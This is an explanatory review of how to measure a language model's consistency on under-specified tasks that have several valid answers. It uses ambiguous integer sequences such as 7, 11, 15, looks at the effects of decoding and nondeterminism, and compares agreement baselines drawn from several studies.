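# Evaluating consistency in language models on under-specified tasks with several valid answers

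## What does consistency mean when several answers are right?

A language model is consistent when its answers agree across prompts that should depend on the same choice. Researchers usually measure consistency by rewording or repeating a question that has one right answer. A smaller body of work uses tasks with two or more correct answers. On these tasks, a model's answers can all be correct and still contradict each other, so consistency can in principle be measured separately from the model's knowledge.

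*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) gives the simple example of the sequence 7, 11, 15, which can continue with either 19 or 15 depending on the rule. The rule 4x + 3 produces the sequence for x = 1, 2 and 3, and its next value is 19. The other rule multiplies x by 3, then combines the result with 3 by "bitwise OR", which writes both numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever either of them has a 1. This gives 7, 11 and 15 for x = 2, 3 and 4. For x = 5 it gives 15 again, because 15 is 1111 in binary and already has a 1 everywhere that 3 does.

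Suppose a model answers 19 when asked for the next number in one conversation, and gives the bitwise rule when asked for the rule in another. Each answer is valid, but the rule does not produce 19. Bartsch and colleagues use the term cross-context consistency for agreement between answers like these, where the model cannot see one conversation while answering in the other.

An under-specified task, then, is one whose wording or data leave two or more different answers correct. A valid answer is any answer that satisfies everything the task states, whether or not its author had it in mind. Number sequences need one more ingredient, a hypothesis space: a fixed list of rules relative to which answers count as valid. Without such a list anything goes, since some polynomial runs through 7, 11, 15 and any fourth number you like. Correctness belongs to a single answer, which is either valid or not.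 Consistency belongs to a pair of answers (or a larger set), and one can check it without knowing whether either answer is valid. All four combinations can occur:

| | The two answers agree | The two answers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Both correct** | Next number 19, rule 4x + 3 | Next number 19, rule "3x OR 3" |
| **Both wrong** | Next number 20, rule 5x | Next number 20, rule 2x + 1 |

In the bottom row, 5x gives 5, 10, 15, 20. That fits the model's own answer of 20 but not the sequence in the question. The rule 2x + 1 fits neither: it gives only odd numbers, so it never reaches 20, and its values rise by 2 at each step, while those in the question rise by 4. (The score that Bartsch and colleagues use is stricter than the table: the rule must also reproduce the numbers in the question, so the 5x pair would fail.)

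### Why one right answer is not enough

The idea that a model can be consistent and wrong is older than the work on under-specified tasks. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested early fill-in-the-blank models such as BERT on the same factual question in different wordings, for example "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on". A model that fills in NBC for one and ABC for the other is inconsistent. The paper states that consistent answers need not be true. One baseline it tested, which always gives the most common answer for the type of fact in question, was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

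Accuracy and consistency were harder to separate in real models. The larger version of BERT reached 48.1% accuracy and 61.1% consistency. Its consistency was 65.2% on facts it answered correctly under at least one wording, and 48.1% on the rest. Some of that gap would be expected from arithmetic alone, because any two correct responses to a question with one right answer must match. A model that is always right is therefore always consistent, and one that is right 95% of the time on each of two wordings must give the same answer to both at least 90% of the time.

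On an under-specified task, a model with perfect accuracy may still be inconsistent, because it may pick a different valid answer each time. This matters for an objection to measuring reliability discussed in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which is that a capable enough model will simply be reliable. The paper accepts this for perfect accuracy but replies that current agents are far from it on realistic benchmarks. That reply is fair for the paper's purposes, but its measure of "outcome consistency" would miss variation among valid answers. It looks at whether an agent repeatedly succeeds or repeatedly fails at a task, so an agent that alternates between two correct answers gets the highest score.

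Elazar and colleagues left relations with several correct answers out of their consistency measure, since two different answers could both be true. For example, Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names Albania for one wording and Bulgaria for another has made no error. Bartsch and colleagues instead designed their test around this ambiguity.

### From probabilities to an answer

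Whether two answers agree depends partly on how the software around the model turns its probabilities into text. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

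Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example in which a customer-support agent has four possible next tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of the most likely token to 87%, and raising T to 2 reduces it to 45%.

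Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in the example it takes the first option every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would take the first option in about 64 runs out of 100. Either way, the chosen token becomes part of the model's input for the next step, so one early draw can set the direction of the whole answer.

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling matters a good deal for a consistency test. Suppose a model gives 60% to the rule 4x + 3 and 40% to the bitwise rule, and splits the same way between 19 and 15 when asked for the next number. Under greedy decoding it answers "19" and "4x + 3" every time and looks perfectly consistent. Under sampling, with independent draws, the same model's two answers match only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Greedy decoding can also make the model look inconsistent. If the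 wording of the number question makes 15 slightly more likely than 19, the two answers conflict in every run. Bartsch and colleagues deliberately used greedy decoding for their main experiments, as a best case to show whether a model can be consistent when the decoding method favours consistency.

Greedy decoding is nearly deterministic, but its output can vary because computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of a sum. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), that order depends partly on how many requests a server processes together, and when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. In a controlled test reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B gave a different greedy output, from the 58th token on, when a fixed prompt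 ran in a batch of eight identical prompts instead of alone. Three larger batches gave the same output as the solo run, so the test shows that batch size can change the output but gives little evidence of how often it does.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of up to 9% across twelve hardware and batch settings, all with greedy decoding. The variation almost vanished with a more precise number format. Two greedy answers may therefore differ only because of rounding errors, which is a reason to repeat a test several times, as Bartsch and colleagues did.

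Some newer models do not let users set the temperature. Rabanser and colleagues could not set it for the reasoning models in their study and kept the providers' defaults. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists the sampling settings as removed for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Researchers cannot rerun a temperature-zero experiment from 2023 unchanged on such models. The nearest substitute is to draw many samples and look at how the answers are distributed.

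### Two things called self-consistency

Bartsch and colleagues use "self-consistency" to mean that a model's answers fit together. The term also names a decoding method, which is probably better known. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled a model's reasoning and answer many times for each question, discarded the reasoning, and took a majority vote over the final answers. With 40 samples per question, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

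Wang and colleagues' method assumes that a problem has only one correct answer and that the answers come from a fixed set. Correct lines of reasoning should then converge on the same result, while mistakes scatter. Under-specified tasks violate the first assumption. If 19 and 15 are both right, a vote between them removes no error. It returns whichever valid answer the model gives more often and discards the disagreement that a consistency test is meant to measure. A model that needs the vote to give a stable answer is not very self-consistent in the other sense of the word.

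### Which questions have several right answers

Questions can have several valid answers for different reasons. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) sorts queries by whether they leave out constraints that an answer depends on, and by whether their set of valid answers is finite or unbounded. The examples in the table come from that paper.

| | Under-specified | Well specified |
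|---|---|---|
| **Finite answer set** | "Which continent is the most diverse?" | "List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025." |
| **Unbounded answer set** | "Why do people lie?" | "Write a poem about AI." |

They count the poem as well specified because the request is clear, even though endlessly many poems would satisfy it. Their sense of "under-specified" is narrower than the one defined above, which covers any task with more than one correct answer.

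The ambiguous number sequences belong in the top left cell. The data fit more than one rule, and the hypothesis space limits the valid rules to a finite list. This cell is the most convenient for experimenters, who can list every valid answer in advance and check responses against the list. Responses are harder to check when a request for a computer program omits a detail, such as how to order two entries with the same date. The request may have few possible readings, but each can be coded in any number of ways, so someone has to decide when two programs count as the same answer. Kirsten and colleagues face this problem with mathematical proofs, which they group by strategy before counting. When a human or a model does the grouping, some of the apparent inconsistency may come from that judge rather than from the model being tested.

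Bartsch and colleagues chose integer sequences to avoid this difficulty and to exclude failures that come from misreading ordinary language, which can be mistaken for inconsistency. This makes the task artificial, and they say that results on it may not carry over to other tasks.

Under-specified questions and questions with several valid answers seem to be common in ordinary use. Kirsten and colleagues had GPT-4o label 500 real questions from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. It marked 75% of them as having more than one valid answer, and more than 75% as under-specified. I would treat the exact figures with caution, because the questions were all short and in English, and the labelling prompt counted an answer as one of several whenever different people could reply differently. But such questions would be common even if the true share were much lower.

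### When agreement is wanted

Users may not want a model to give the same valid answer every time. Kirsten and colleagues found that when Meta's Llama 4 was asked 100 times for a short article about a well-known physicist, it wrote about Stephen Hawking every time. This would score 100% for consistency, but they call it narrowness and point out that a whole class of students could end up with essays on the same person.

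Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, list eight task types to show how the variation users expect depends on the task. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should get the same answer every time. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers, and naming a different country counts as a meaningful difference. For riddles and stories, users expect the content to change, not just the wording. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish a coding agent in an automated pipeline, whose users expect identical inputs to give identical outputs, from a brainstorming tool, which should not produce the same ideas each time.

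Advice is a harder case. Jain and colleagues put it among the tasks where different views are welcome, with "What is a good Mother's Day gift?" as their example. Two people who ask that question lose nothing if they get different suggestions. But if someone asks for a recommendation and later asks for the reasons behind it, the reasons have to match the recommendation. Consistency seems to matter when someone has to use the answers together. For example, a coding agent can write dates with either the day or the month first, but the code that reads them has to use the same format.

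Answers given to different users may also need to agree, for the sake of fairness. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's refund agent that approves a request in three of five attempts and denies the identical request in the other two. Even if the airline's policy allowed either decision, two customers in the same position would have good reason to complain if only one got a refund.

A developer may want stable decisions and varied ideas from the same model. Rabanser and colleagues treat sampling temperature as the setting that trades one against the other. But temperature seems to have little effect on content, at least in Google's Gemini 3, the only model for which Kirsten and colleagues varied it. When they raised it from 0.5 to 1.5, the prose changed, but the range of people the model wrote about hardly widened.

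## How is a task with several provably valid answers built?

To test whether a model keeps to one valid answer, researchers first need questions that provably have several. Number sequences can supply these questions, but by default they have too many valid answers, because a formula can be found to make any number the next term. For example, the formula 4x + 3 + 13.5(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) continues 7, 11, 15 with 100. The product of the three brackets is zero at x = 1, 2 and 3, so the first three terms are the same as for 4x + 3. At x = 4, the extra part adds 81 to the 19 that 4x + 3 gives.

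The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a general form of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined the word "grue" so that it applies to things examined before some time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every green emerald examined before t is therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds first examined later will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue. Goodman answered that we are right to rely on words like "green" because they have a long record of use in predictions.

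Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), applied a similar example to a person following a rule. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Their past sums fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke asks what fact about this person makes 125, rather than 5, the right answer to 68 + 57. Their past answers cannot settle this. Similarly, when a model continues 7, 11, 15 with 19, its answer fits many rules, so a consistency test has to ask for the rule as well.

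A test designer has to decide which continuations of a sequence to accept. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020), a paper on a program that searches for the rules behind sequences, raises the question of why anyone should favor some continuations over others when a finite sequence always has many interpretations. One solution is to define a hypothesis space, a set of candidate rules, which Bartsch and colleagues used to find sequences with several valid answers. Another is to rank rules by simplicity and accept only what the simplest ones predict. The designers of an older intelligence test, the C-test, did this to exclude sequences with several valid answers.

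### Searching for rules that agree and then part

Bartsch and colleagues started from eight templates, each a formula in x with two gaps for constants. They filled the gaps with whole numbers from 0 to 4. The table gives one example of each template.

| Template | Rule | Constants | Terms from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | ax + b | a = 4, b = 3 | 7, 11, 15, 19 |
| Geometric | (ax) × b | a = 2, b = 3 | 6, 12, 18, 24 |
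| Exponential | (ax) to the power b | a = 2, b = 2 | 4, 16, 36, 64 |
| Power | a to the power (bx) | a = 2, b = 1 | 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| Bitwise OR | (ax) OR b | a = 3, b = 3 | 3, 7, 11, 15 |
| Modular | remainder when b + 1 divides ax | a = 1, b = 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Indexing | whole numbers, skipping those that both a + 1 and b + 1 divide | a = 4, b = 4 | 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| Recursive | f(0) = 1, then f(x) = a × x × f(x − 1) + b | a = 1, b = 0 | 1, 2, 6, 24 |

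The template names are imprecise. The "geometric" template produces only multiples of a × b, while the "power" template produces geometric progressions in the usual sense. The indexing rule counts positions from zero, so its row starts at 2 rather than 1.

Each template has 25 possible pairs of constants, which would make 200 functions, but the paper reports 197. One of the missing three is presumably the indexing rule with both constants at zero, since it skips every number and produces nothing.

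The search for ambiguous sequences then runs as follows:

1. Take two functions from the list.
2. Choose a starting value of x for each. They need not be the same, and the search allows an offset of up to 4.
3. Compare the two outputs term by term, and drop the pair at the first mismatch.
4. If every shown term agrees, compute one more term from each function. If these differ, store both functions and the sequence.

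If the offsets run from 0 to 4, each pair of functions has 25 combinations of starting points, and the whole search needs just under a million comparisons. A computer can easily run them all. Nobody has to judge whether a sequence is ambiguous, and anyone who doubts an item can run the two functions and compare their outputs.

The last step matters because different rules often give the same numbers. *Introspective Truthfulness in LLMs via Self-Consistency*, a set of slides on the same experiments, lists x¹ and x + 0 as two explanations of 1, 2, 3, 4. These rules match at every term, so a model that switches between them has not contradicted itself about the sequence. A useful item needs rules that give different next numbers.

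A single rule can produce different continuations because the sequence can start at any value of x. The rule "x OR 3" produces 3, 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 7 from x = 1 onwards. Shown only 3, 3, a model could continue with 3 (starting at x = 1) or 7 (starting at x = 2), and give the same rule either way. The algorithm as printed also pairs every function with itself, so it would find this case. Such an item makes the test weaker because the rule a model names does not determine its continuation.

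### The sequence 7, 11, 15 in full

The rule 4x + 3 continues the sequence with 19, and the bitwise rule continues it with 15. The bitwise rule works on binary digits, which stand for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on from right to left, so 6 is 0110 (4 + 2) and 3 is 0011 (2 + 1). OR keeps every 1 from either number, so 6 OR 3 is 0111, which is 7.

| x | 3x | 3x in binary | 3 in binary | Result of OR | Value |
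|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0110 | 0011 | 0111 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 1001 | 0011 | 1011 | 11 |
| 4 | 12 | 1100 | 0011 | 1111 | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | 1111 | 0011 | 1111 | 15 |

The expression (3x) OR 3 at first matches a sequence that rises by 4, because an OR with 3 sets the last two binary digits to 1. This is the same as rounding 3x down to a multiple of 4 and then adding 3. For x = 2, 3 and 4, the values of 3x are 6, 9 and 12, which round down to 4, 8 and 12, so the results are 7, 11 and 15. At x = 5, 3x is 15, which also rounds down to 12, so the result stays at 15. At x = 6 it rises to 19.

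The list also has a third rule, (4x) OR 3. A multiple of 4 ends in two zeros in binary, so an OR with 3 has the same effect as adding 3, and this rule gives the same numbers as 4x + 3 for every x. The sequence therefore has three valid rules and two valid continuations. A model that answers 19 in one conversation and "(4x) OR 3" in another is consistent, even if the sequence was written with 4x + 3 in mind. A scorer can detect this by running the rules but not by comparing their text.

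### What the prompt has to state

Bartsch and colleagues list the eight templates in the instructions before each question, so that a model could in principle recognise the ambiguity. Without the list, a model might answer 19 because it never considered bitwise operations, and its answers would be consistent even though it had not chosen between alternatives. The designer would also have to decide how to treat rules other than the eight templates, such as the polynomial that leads to 100.

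The agreement check does not depend on the list, because a scorer can run unlisted code from a model and see whether it produces the model's own continuation. The list establishes that the question has a known set of valid answers. Sometimes a reader can see without a list that several answers are valid. For example, the slides use the sequence 2, 4, which continues with 6 if the numbers go up by two and with 8 if they double.

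The printed instructions, however, show the templates with the letters a and b without stating that the constants stop at 4, and one of the worked examples in the prompt uses a 5. A model that follows the templates as written can therefore use rules that are not in the dataset. For instance, 4x mod 17 gives 7, 11 and 15 at x = 6, 7 and 8, and then 2 at x = 9. The modular template allows this rule and the instructions permit any starting point, so 2 is a valid next term under the instructions, but not under the dataset's 197 functions.

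The starting index can change the set of valid answers just as much. In their main prompt, Bartsch and colleagues told the model that a sequence may begin at any index. In a later experiment they dropped that warning, and in some prompts for explanations they told the model to assume that the first number was f(0), the second f(1) and so on. Under that instruction, 7, 11, 15 has no valid rule in the list, because no listed function exceeds 4 at x = 0, although 4x + 7 would fit if larger constants were allowed. Anyone who changes the wording of such a test has to run the search again, because an item with two valid answers under one convention can have one or none under another.

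Each prompt also contains worked examples from the same function space, and these can be ambiguous themselves. One example gives the sequence 2, 3, 4 and the answer 5, but 6 (skipping multiples of 5) and 0 (remainders after division by 5) are also valid. Ambiguous examples might push a model towards particular answers. Bartsch and colleagues drew their examples at random and averaged over several runs to limit any such effect.

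### How many ambiguous sequences?

The paper gives several figures for the size of its dataset. In describing the data, it reports 140 unambiguous and 57 ambiguous sequences. In describing the consistency experiment, it reports 196 ambiguous sequences with two numbers shown, 76 with three and 140 with four. A later experiment uses "the full set of 40 functions" that generated ambiguous sequences.

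The rise from 76 to 140 is odd, because one would expect the count to fall as the model sees more numbers. If the first number is deleted from an ambiguous sequence of four, the two rules still produce the other three and still give different next numbers. The shorter sequence is therefore ambiguous too, provided the search allows the later starting points. A rise is still possible, because several four-number sequences can have the same last three numbers.

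Most of these figures probably count functions. The figures 140 and 57 add up to 197, the number of functions in the list, and the test on unambiguous items used four numbers. If 57 is the right figure for four numbers, the series is 196, 76, 57, which falls as expected. With only two numbers shown, nearly every function in the list would then have at least one other function that fits the same numbers. This doesn't explain the 40.

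The paper's definition of "unambiguous" may have added to the confusion. Its main text requires a single valid continuation, while its appendix describes a search for sequences that only one function generates. The paper's example, 4, 6, 8, meets only the first requirement, because 2x (starting at x = 2) and 2x + 2 (starting at x = 1) both generate it and both continue with 10.

This affects how far a percentage can be relied on, because one changed answer moves a score by almost 2 points with 57 items and by less than 1 point with 140. It doesn't affect whether a given item is valid, which anyone can check by running the functions. Bartsch and colleagues released their code, and it would be sensible to rerun the search before using the dataset again.

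### The C-test and the opposite aim

Most sequence tests are meant to have one right answer per item, and their designers treat ambiguity as a defect. The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague introduced in 1998, is the most careful example. Its items are series of letters that short computer programs produce. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) give examples such as a, d, g, j, which continues with m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x. It alternates between a, z, y, x, which runs backwards through the alphabet, and a, c, e, which skips every other letter, so the next letter is g.

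The C-test required that no other rule of similar complexity fit a series and predict a different next letter, a property its designers call unquestionability. It could not rule out every other rule, because there is always a program that prints the given letters and then any letter you like. The series a, b, b, c, c fails the requirement. The rule could be one a, two b's and three c's, which makes the next letter c, or a single a and then every letter twice, which makes it d. Programs for the two rules have about the same length, so there is no good reason to call either answer the right one.

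Adding letters removes the ambiguity. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* tested its program on 30 sequences, including a, b, b, c, c, c, d, d, d, d, e and a, b, b, c, c, d, d, e, e, which begin with the same five letters. The test that rejects those five letters alone accepts both longer sequences. A consistency test would instead use the five-letter sequence as an item.

In a new version of the test, Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, replaces computer programs with descriptions in ordinary English, such as "the odd numbers". One language model runs a description, writing out the sequence that it describes. Another sets its cost according to how surprising its wording is:

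c(p) = −Σ log₂ P(token | earlier tokens)

A token to which the model gives a probability of one in eight costs 3 bits, so short descriptions in common words are cheap. Let p* be the cheapest description that produces the whole intended sequence. The item is unquestionable after L terms if every description q that

- reproduces the first L terms, and
- costs no more than c(p*) + δ

also gives the same next terms as p*. The margin δ is the cost of the cheapest exception clause, such as "except …". It disposes of rivals like "the odd numbers, but the sixth is 100", which would otherwise spoil every item. In this scheme quus is just addition with an expensive exception attached.

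The definition also explains why longer sequences have fewer rivals. The description "the odd numbers" stays the same length however many terms the test shows, but a list of the terms gets longer with each one, and a rule with exceptions gets longer whenever it needs another exception. Eventually every rival description is too long to qualify. An item fails if its best rule is hardly shorter than a plain list, because a list can end with anything.

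Goodman would have objected that simplicity depends on the language. In a language with basic words for "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" needs an exception clause. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accepted that the original C-test had reduced this subjectivity without removing it. The 2026 version ties the measure to human language by using models trained on human text, but the choice of model still matters. Of 107 valid items, 71 were unquestionable when Qwen3-14B was used to measure simplicity, 76 with the smaller Qwen3-8B and 80 with Phi-4-reasoning.

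The sequence 7, 11, 15 shows the same dependence. Written as Python code, the rules 4x + 3 and (3x) OR 3 have exactly the same number of characters, so a test based on code length would reject the item as questionable. A model trained on human text would probably assign the bitwise rule a much lower probability, so a test based on those probabilities might accept the item with 19 as its only answer. Bartsch and colleagues avoid the issue by treating all 197 functions equally, but their definition of "valid" therefore doesn't account for how natural an answer is. If one valid answer is obvious and the other far-fetched, a model can be consistent just by giving the obvious answer each time, which makes the item a weak test of whether it can hold to a choice.

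Proving that an item is ambiguous is also easier than proving that it is unambiguous. Two simple rules that fit the item but give different answers prove ambiguity. Proving the opposite requires ruling out every simple rival, and the 2026 pipeline cannot check them all. It uses a language model to propose rivals and accepts the item if none is simple enough, so it would miss any rival the model does not propose. If the rules come from a finite list of functions, a computer can check every one and settle both questions.

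Even careful selection leaves some doubt about what counts as a mistake. The Apperception Engine predicted 23 of its 30 sequences correctly and ran out of time or memory on four. On the other three, it found a coherent theory that gave a different continuation, which the paper calls "incorrect", in quotation marks. These theories may well have been more complicated than the intended ones, because the engine returns the simplest theory it has found when its time runs out. If so, they are worse answers by the C-test's standard, but they would still be valid under a fixed list that included them.

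### Items in ordinary language

A Python function returns the same numbers every time, but a rule written in English may not, because a reader has to interpret it. Hernández-Orallo had a language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, write 151 descriptions and then carry them out. A description counted as valid only if at least two of three attempts produced the same sequence and a repeat of the check gave that sequence again. Of the 151 descriptions, 44 (29%) failed before any search for rival answers.

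Inconsistent answers about an ambiguous sentence can also be hard to interpret. Given "Anna told Maria that she had won", a model might reply in one conversation that Anna won, and in another rewrite the sentence as "Anna told Maria that Maria had won". It may have taken a different reading each time, or it may have lost track of the pronoun while rewriting. Bartsch and colleagues used integer sequences to avoid this kind of doubt.

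Even in arithmetic tasks, a mistake can sometimes look like a change of rule. For example, a model that has chosen (3x) OR 3 may miscount and compute the value for x = 6 instead of x = 5. It will then answer 19, which is also the other valid continuation. But most mistakes produce a number that matches no listed rule, so a scorer can tell them apart from a change of rule.

One can write down both readings of the sentence about Anna, but nobody could list the valid answers to most requests that people make of a model. Under-specified programming tasks fall in between, since a test suite can check whether a program fits one reading of the request but cannot produce the readings themselves. Other designers have used small formal puzzles, as in the benchmark HypoSpace, where a computer can list every hypothesis that fits the data.

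## How is consistency scored separately from correctness?

Scoring consistency requires at least two answers from the same model that should be compatible with each other. Researchers get these answers in four main ways. The table illustrates each method with the sequence 7, 11, 15, which continues with 19 under the rule 4x + 3 and with 15 under (3x) OR 3.

| Design | First question | Second question | The answers agree if |
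|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating | What is the next number? | What is the next number? | both give the same number |
| Paraphrasing | What is the next number? | Which number comes after 15? | both give the same number |
| Two tasks | What is the next number? | Which rule produces the sequence? | the rule produces the number |
| Generating, then validating | What is the next number? | Is 19 a correct next number? (if the first answer was 19) | the second answer is yes |

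An unstable choice can cause disagreement in the first three designs, but so can other things, and these differ from design to design.

Repeating the same prompt leaves the fewest other explanations for disagreement between answers, because the question does not change. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) did this with multiple-choice benchmarks, where each answer is a single letter and matches are easy to check. Disagreement comes from the model's own probabilities under sampling, and from rounding differences under greedy decoding. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical once the lab used software whose arithmetic does not depend on how requests are batched. The 80 completions may contain fewer than 80 different answers, because two completions can word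 the same answer differently.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate "outcome consistency" as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04 out of 1. Because the score depends only on whether runs succeed, it misses switches between valid answers. They also compare the actions an agent takes in each run, which could reveal some of these switches, but that measure also counts two routes to the same answer as a difference.

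Paraphrasing tests whether a choice survives a change of wording, but the new wording can accidentally ask a different question. For example, "What is the next number in this arithmetic sequence?" leaves 19 as the only valid answer. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, had people write 7,782 paraphrases for 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems and checked all of them by hand. In one of their examples of an unacceptable paraphrase, two skateboarders who were adjusting their wheels as they walked are re-waxing their boards instead.

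In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to reword about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each, then tested 34 models on the original and reworded versions. On average, 15% to 30% of the questions received at least two different answers across the six wordings. They say that the paraphrases need further checking, so some of this variation may come from rewordings that changed a question's meaning.

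Srikanth and colleagues score a pair of paraphrases as consistent if the model gets both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model answers correctly, the score is the average over problems of

θ² + (1 − θ)²

A model with 80% accuracy can score anywhere from 0.68 to 1 on consistency. It scores 1 if it gets four out of five problems right in every wording and the fifth wrong in every wording, and 0.68 if it gets 80% of the wordings right on every problem. The formula suits their tasks because each has two options and one right answer, so any two wrong answers must match. On an under-specified task, it would count two different answers, such as 19 and 15, as agreement.

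Bartsch and colleagues asked for the rule and the continuation separately. The two answers take different forms, so a model cannot make them agree by repeating a string it tends to produce, as it could in the first two designs. But a model can now fail at either task. It may choose the bitwise rule both times and then make an arithmetic error or write code that does not run. The tasks also differ in difficulty. On unambiguous sequences, every model in the study was better at giving the next number than at giving the rule.

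Generating an answer and verifying it also differ in difficulty. In experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a gap between models' ability to state a fact and to verify it, but only within a certain range of exposure to the fact in training. It also cites work in which models were better at generating than at verifying. A model that rejects its own answer may therefore be better at one of the two tasks.

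### The probability that two answers agree

Suppose that a model gives valid answer i with probability p_i in one context and q_i in the other. If the two draws are independent, the probability that they agree is

P(agree) = Σ p_i q_i

where the sum runs over all valid answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use the same sum for the agreement between two different models on multiple-choice questions. Here are three cases with two valid answers, 19 and 15:

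| First context (19, 15) | Second context (19, 15) | Calculation | Agreement under sampling | Agreement under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 | 50% | depends on how ties are broken |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.81 + 0.01 | 82% | 100% |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.36 + 0.06 | 42% | 0% |

The first row shows that identical answer probabilities do not guarantee agreement. In the other two rows, greedy decoding raises agreement from 82% to 100% and lowers it from 42% to 0%, because it always picks the most probable answer, however small its lead.

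Goel and colleagues make the same point with two pairs of probability distributions. The distributions (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) are almost identical, but their top answers differ, so greedy decoding gives 0% agreement. By the formula, sampled answers would agree about 50% of the time. Greedy decoding gives 100% agreement for (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49), which are very different but have the same top answer. Sampled answers would agree about 51% of the time.

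*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, reports that near-ties are also the items on which answers still vary at temperature zero. A greedy test can therefore produce its most extreme results on the items where it is least repeatable.

When the second question asks for a rule, the probabilities of rules that give the same next number have to be added together. Suppose a model gives 4x + 3 with probability 35%, (4x) OR 3 with 25% and (3x) OR 3 with 40%. The first two rules continue with 19 and the third with 15, so q is 0.6 for 19 and 0.4 for 15. A decoder that returned the single most probable rule would pick (3x) OR 3, which conflicts with a continuation of 19, even though both contexts favour 19.

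### What should a score be compared with?

An agreement rate of 82% should be compared with the rate expected from a model that has no stable choice. One baseline assumes that the model picks uniformly among the valid answers. With k valid answers, the expected agreement is 1/k, or 50% for two. Bartsch and colleagues used a similar baseline that also allowed for each model's error rate. It came to about 15% for GPT-4, far below the model's actual score. Beating the uniform baseline shows only that a model doesn't choose uniformly at random, which is unsurprising because a language model would probably not assign equal probability to 4x + 3 and (3x) OR 3.

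A fixed preference is enough to raise agreement above the level expected from random choice. If a model picks the simpler of two valid rules 90% of the time in both contexts, its answers will agree 82% of the time, even if it chooses each one independently.

In Lunardi and colleagues' results, four of the weakest models have the same accuracy as one another on each of the six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%. The most likely explanation is that each model picked the same option number every time. Since the options stayed in the same order in every paraphrase, such a model would be perfectly consistent regardless of the question. Accuracy and consistency were negatively correlated (−0.51) among models with up to 15 billion parameters, but strongly positively correlated (0.79) among larger ones.

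A stricter baseline therefore accounts for the model's preferences, in one of two ways. The first pools all items. If a model chooses the simpler rule on 90% of items in each context, the baseline is 82%. An observed consistency of 95% would then mean that the exceptions tend to fall on the same sequences in both contexts. A general preference for simple rules could not fully explain this, because the model's choice would also have to depend on the particular sequence in a similar way for both tasks.

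The second way estimates p and q for each item from many samples and applies the formula item by item. Agreement can exceed this baseline only by luck or because one answer depends on the other. Answers from separate conversations cannot depend on each other, because the model does not see one when it gives the other, so any excess there is luck. A perfect cross-context score is evidence of a strong preference that both contexts share, not that the model made a choice once and kept to it. Testing for that requires the second answer to come from a conversation that contains the first choice, as in a forking test, which copies a conversation and asks a different question in each copy.

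Goel and colleagues use a standard formula to put such comparisons on one scale:

adjusted agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A score of 0 means no more agreement than the baseline predicts, and 1 means perfect agreement. The original work calculates expected agreement from accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they are unrelated. When several answers are valid, expected agreement has to be calculated from how often each answer is preferred. With two valid answers, an observed agreement rate of 82% gives an adjusted score of 0.64 against a uniform baseline and 0 against a baseline that assumes a shared 90% preference for one answer.

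### Separating errors from changes of choice

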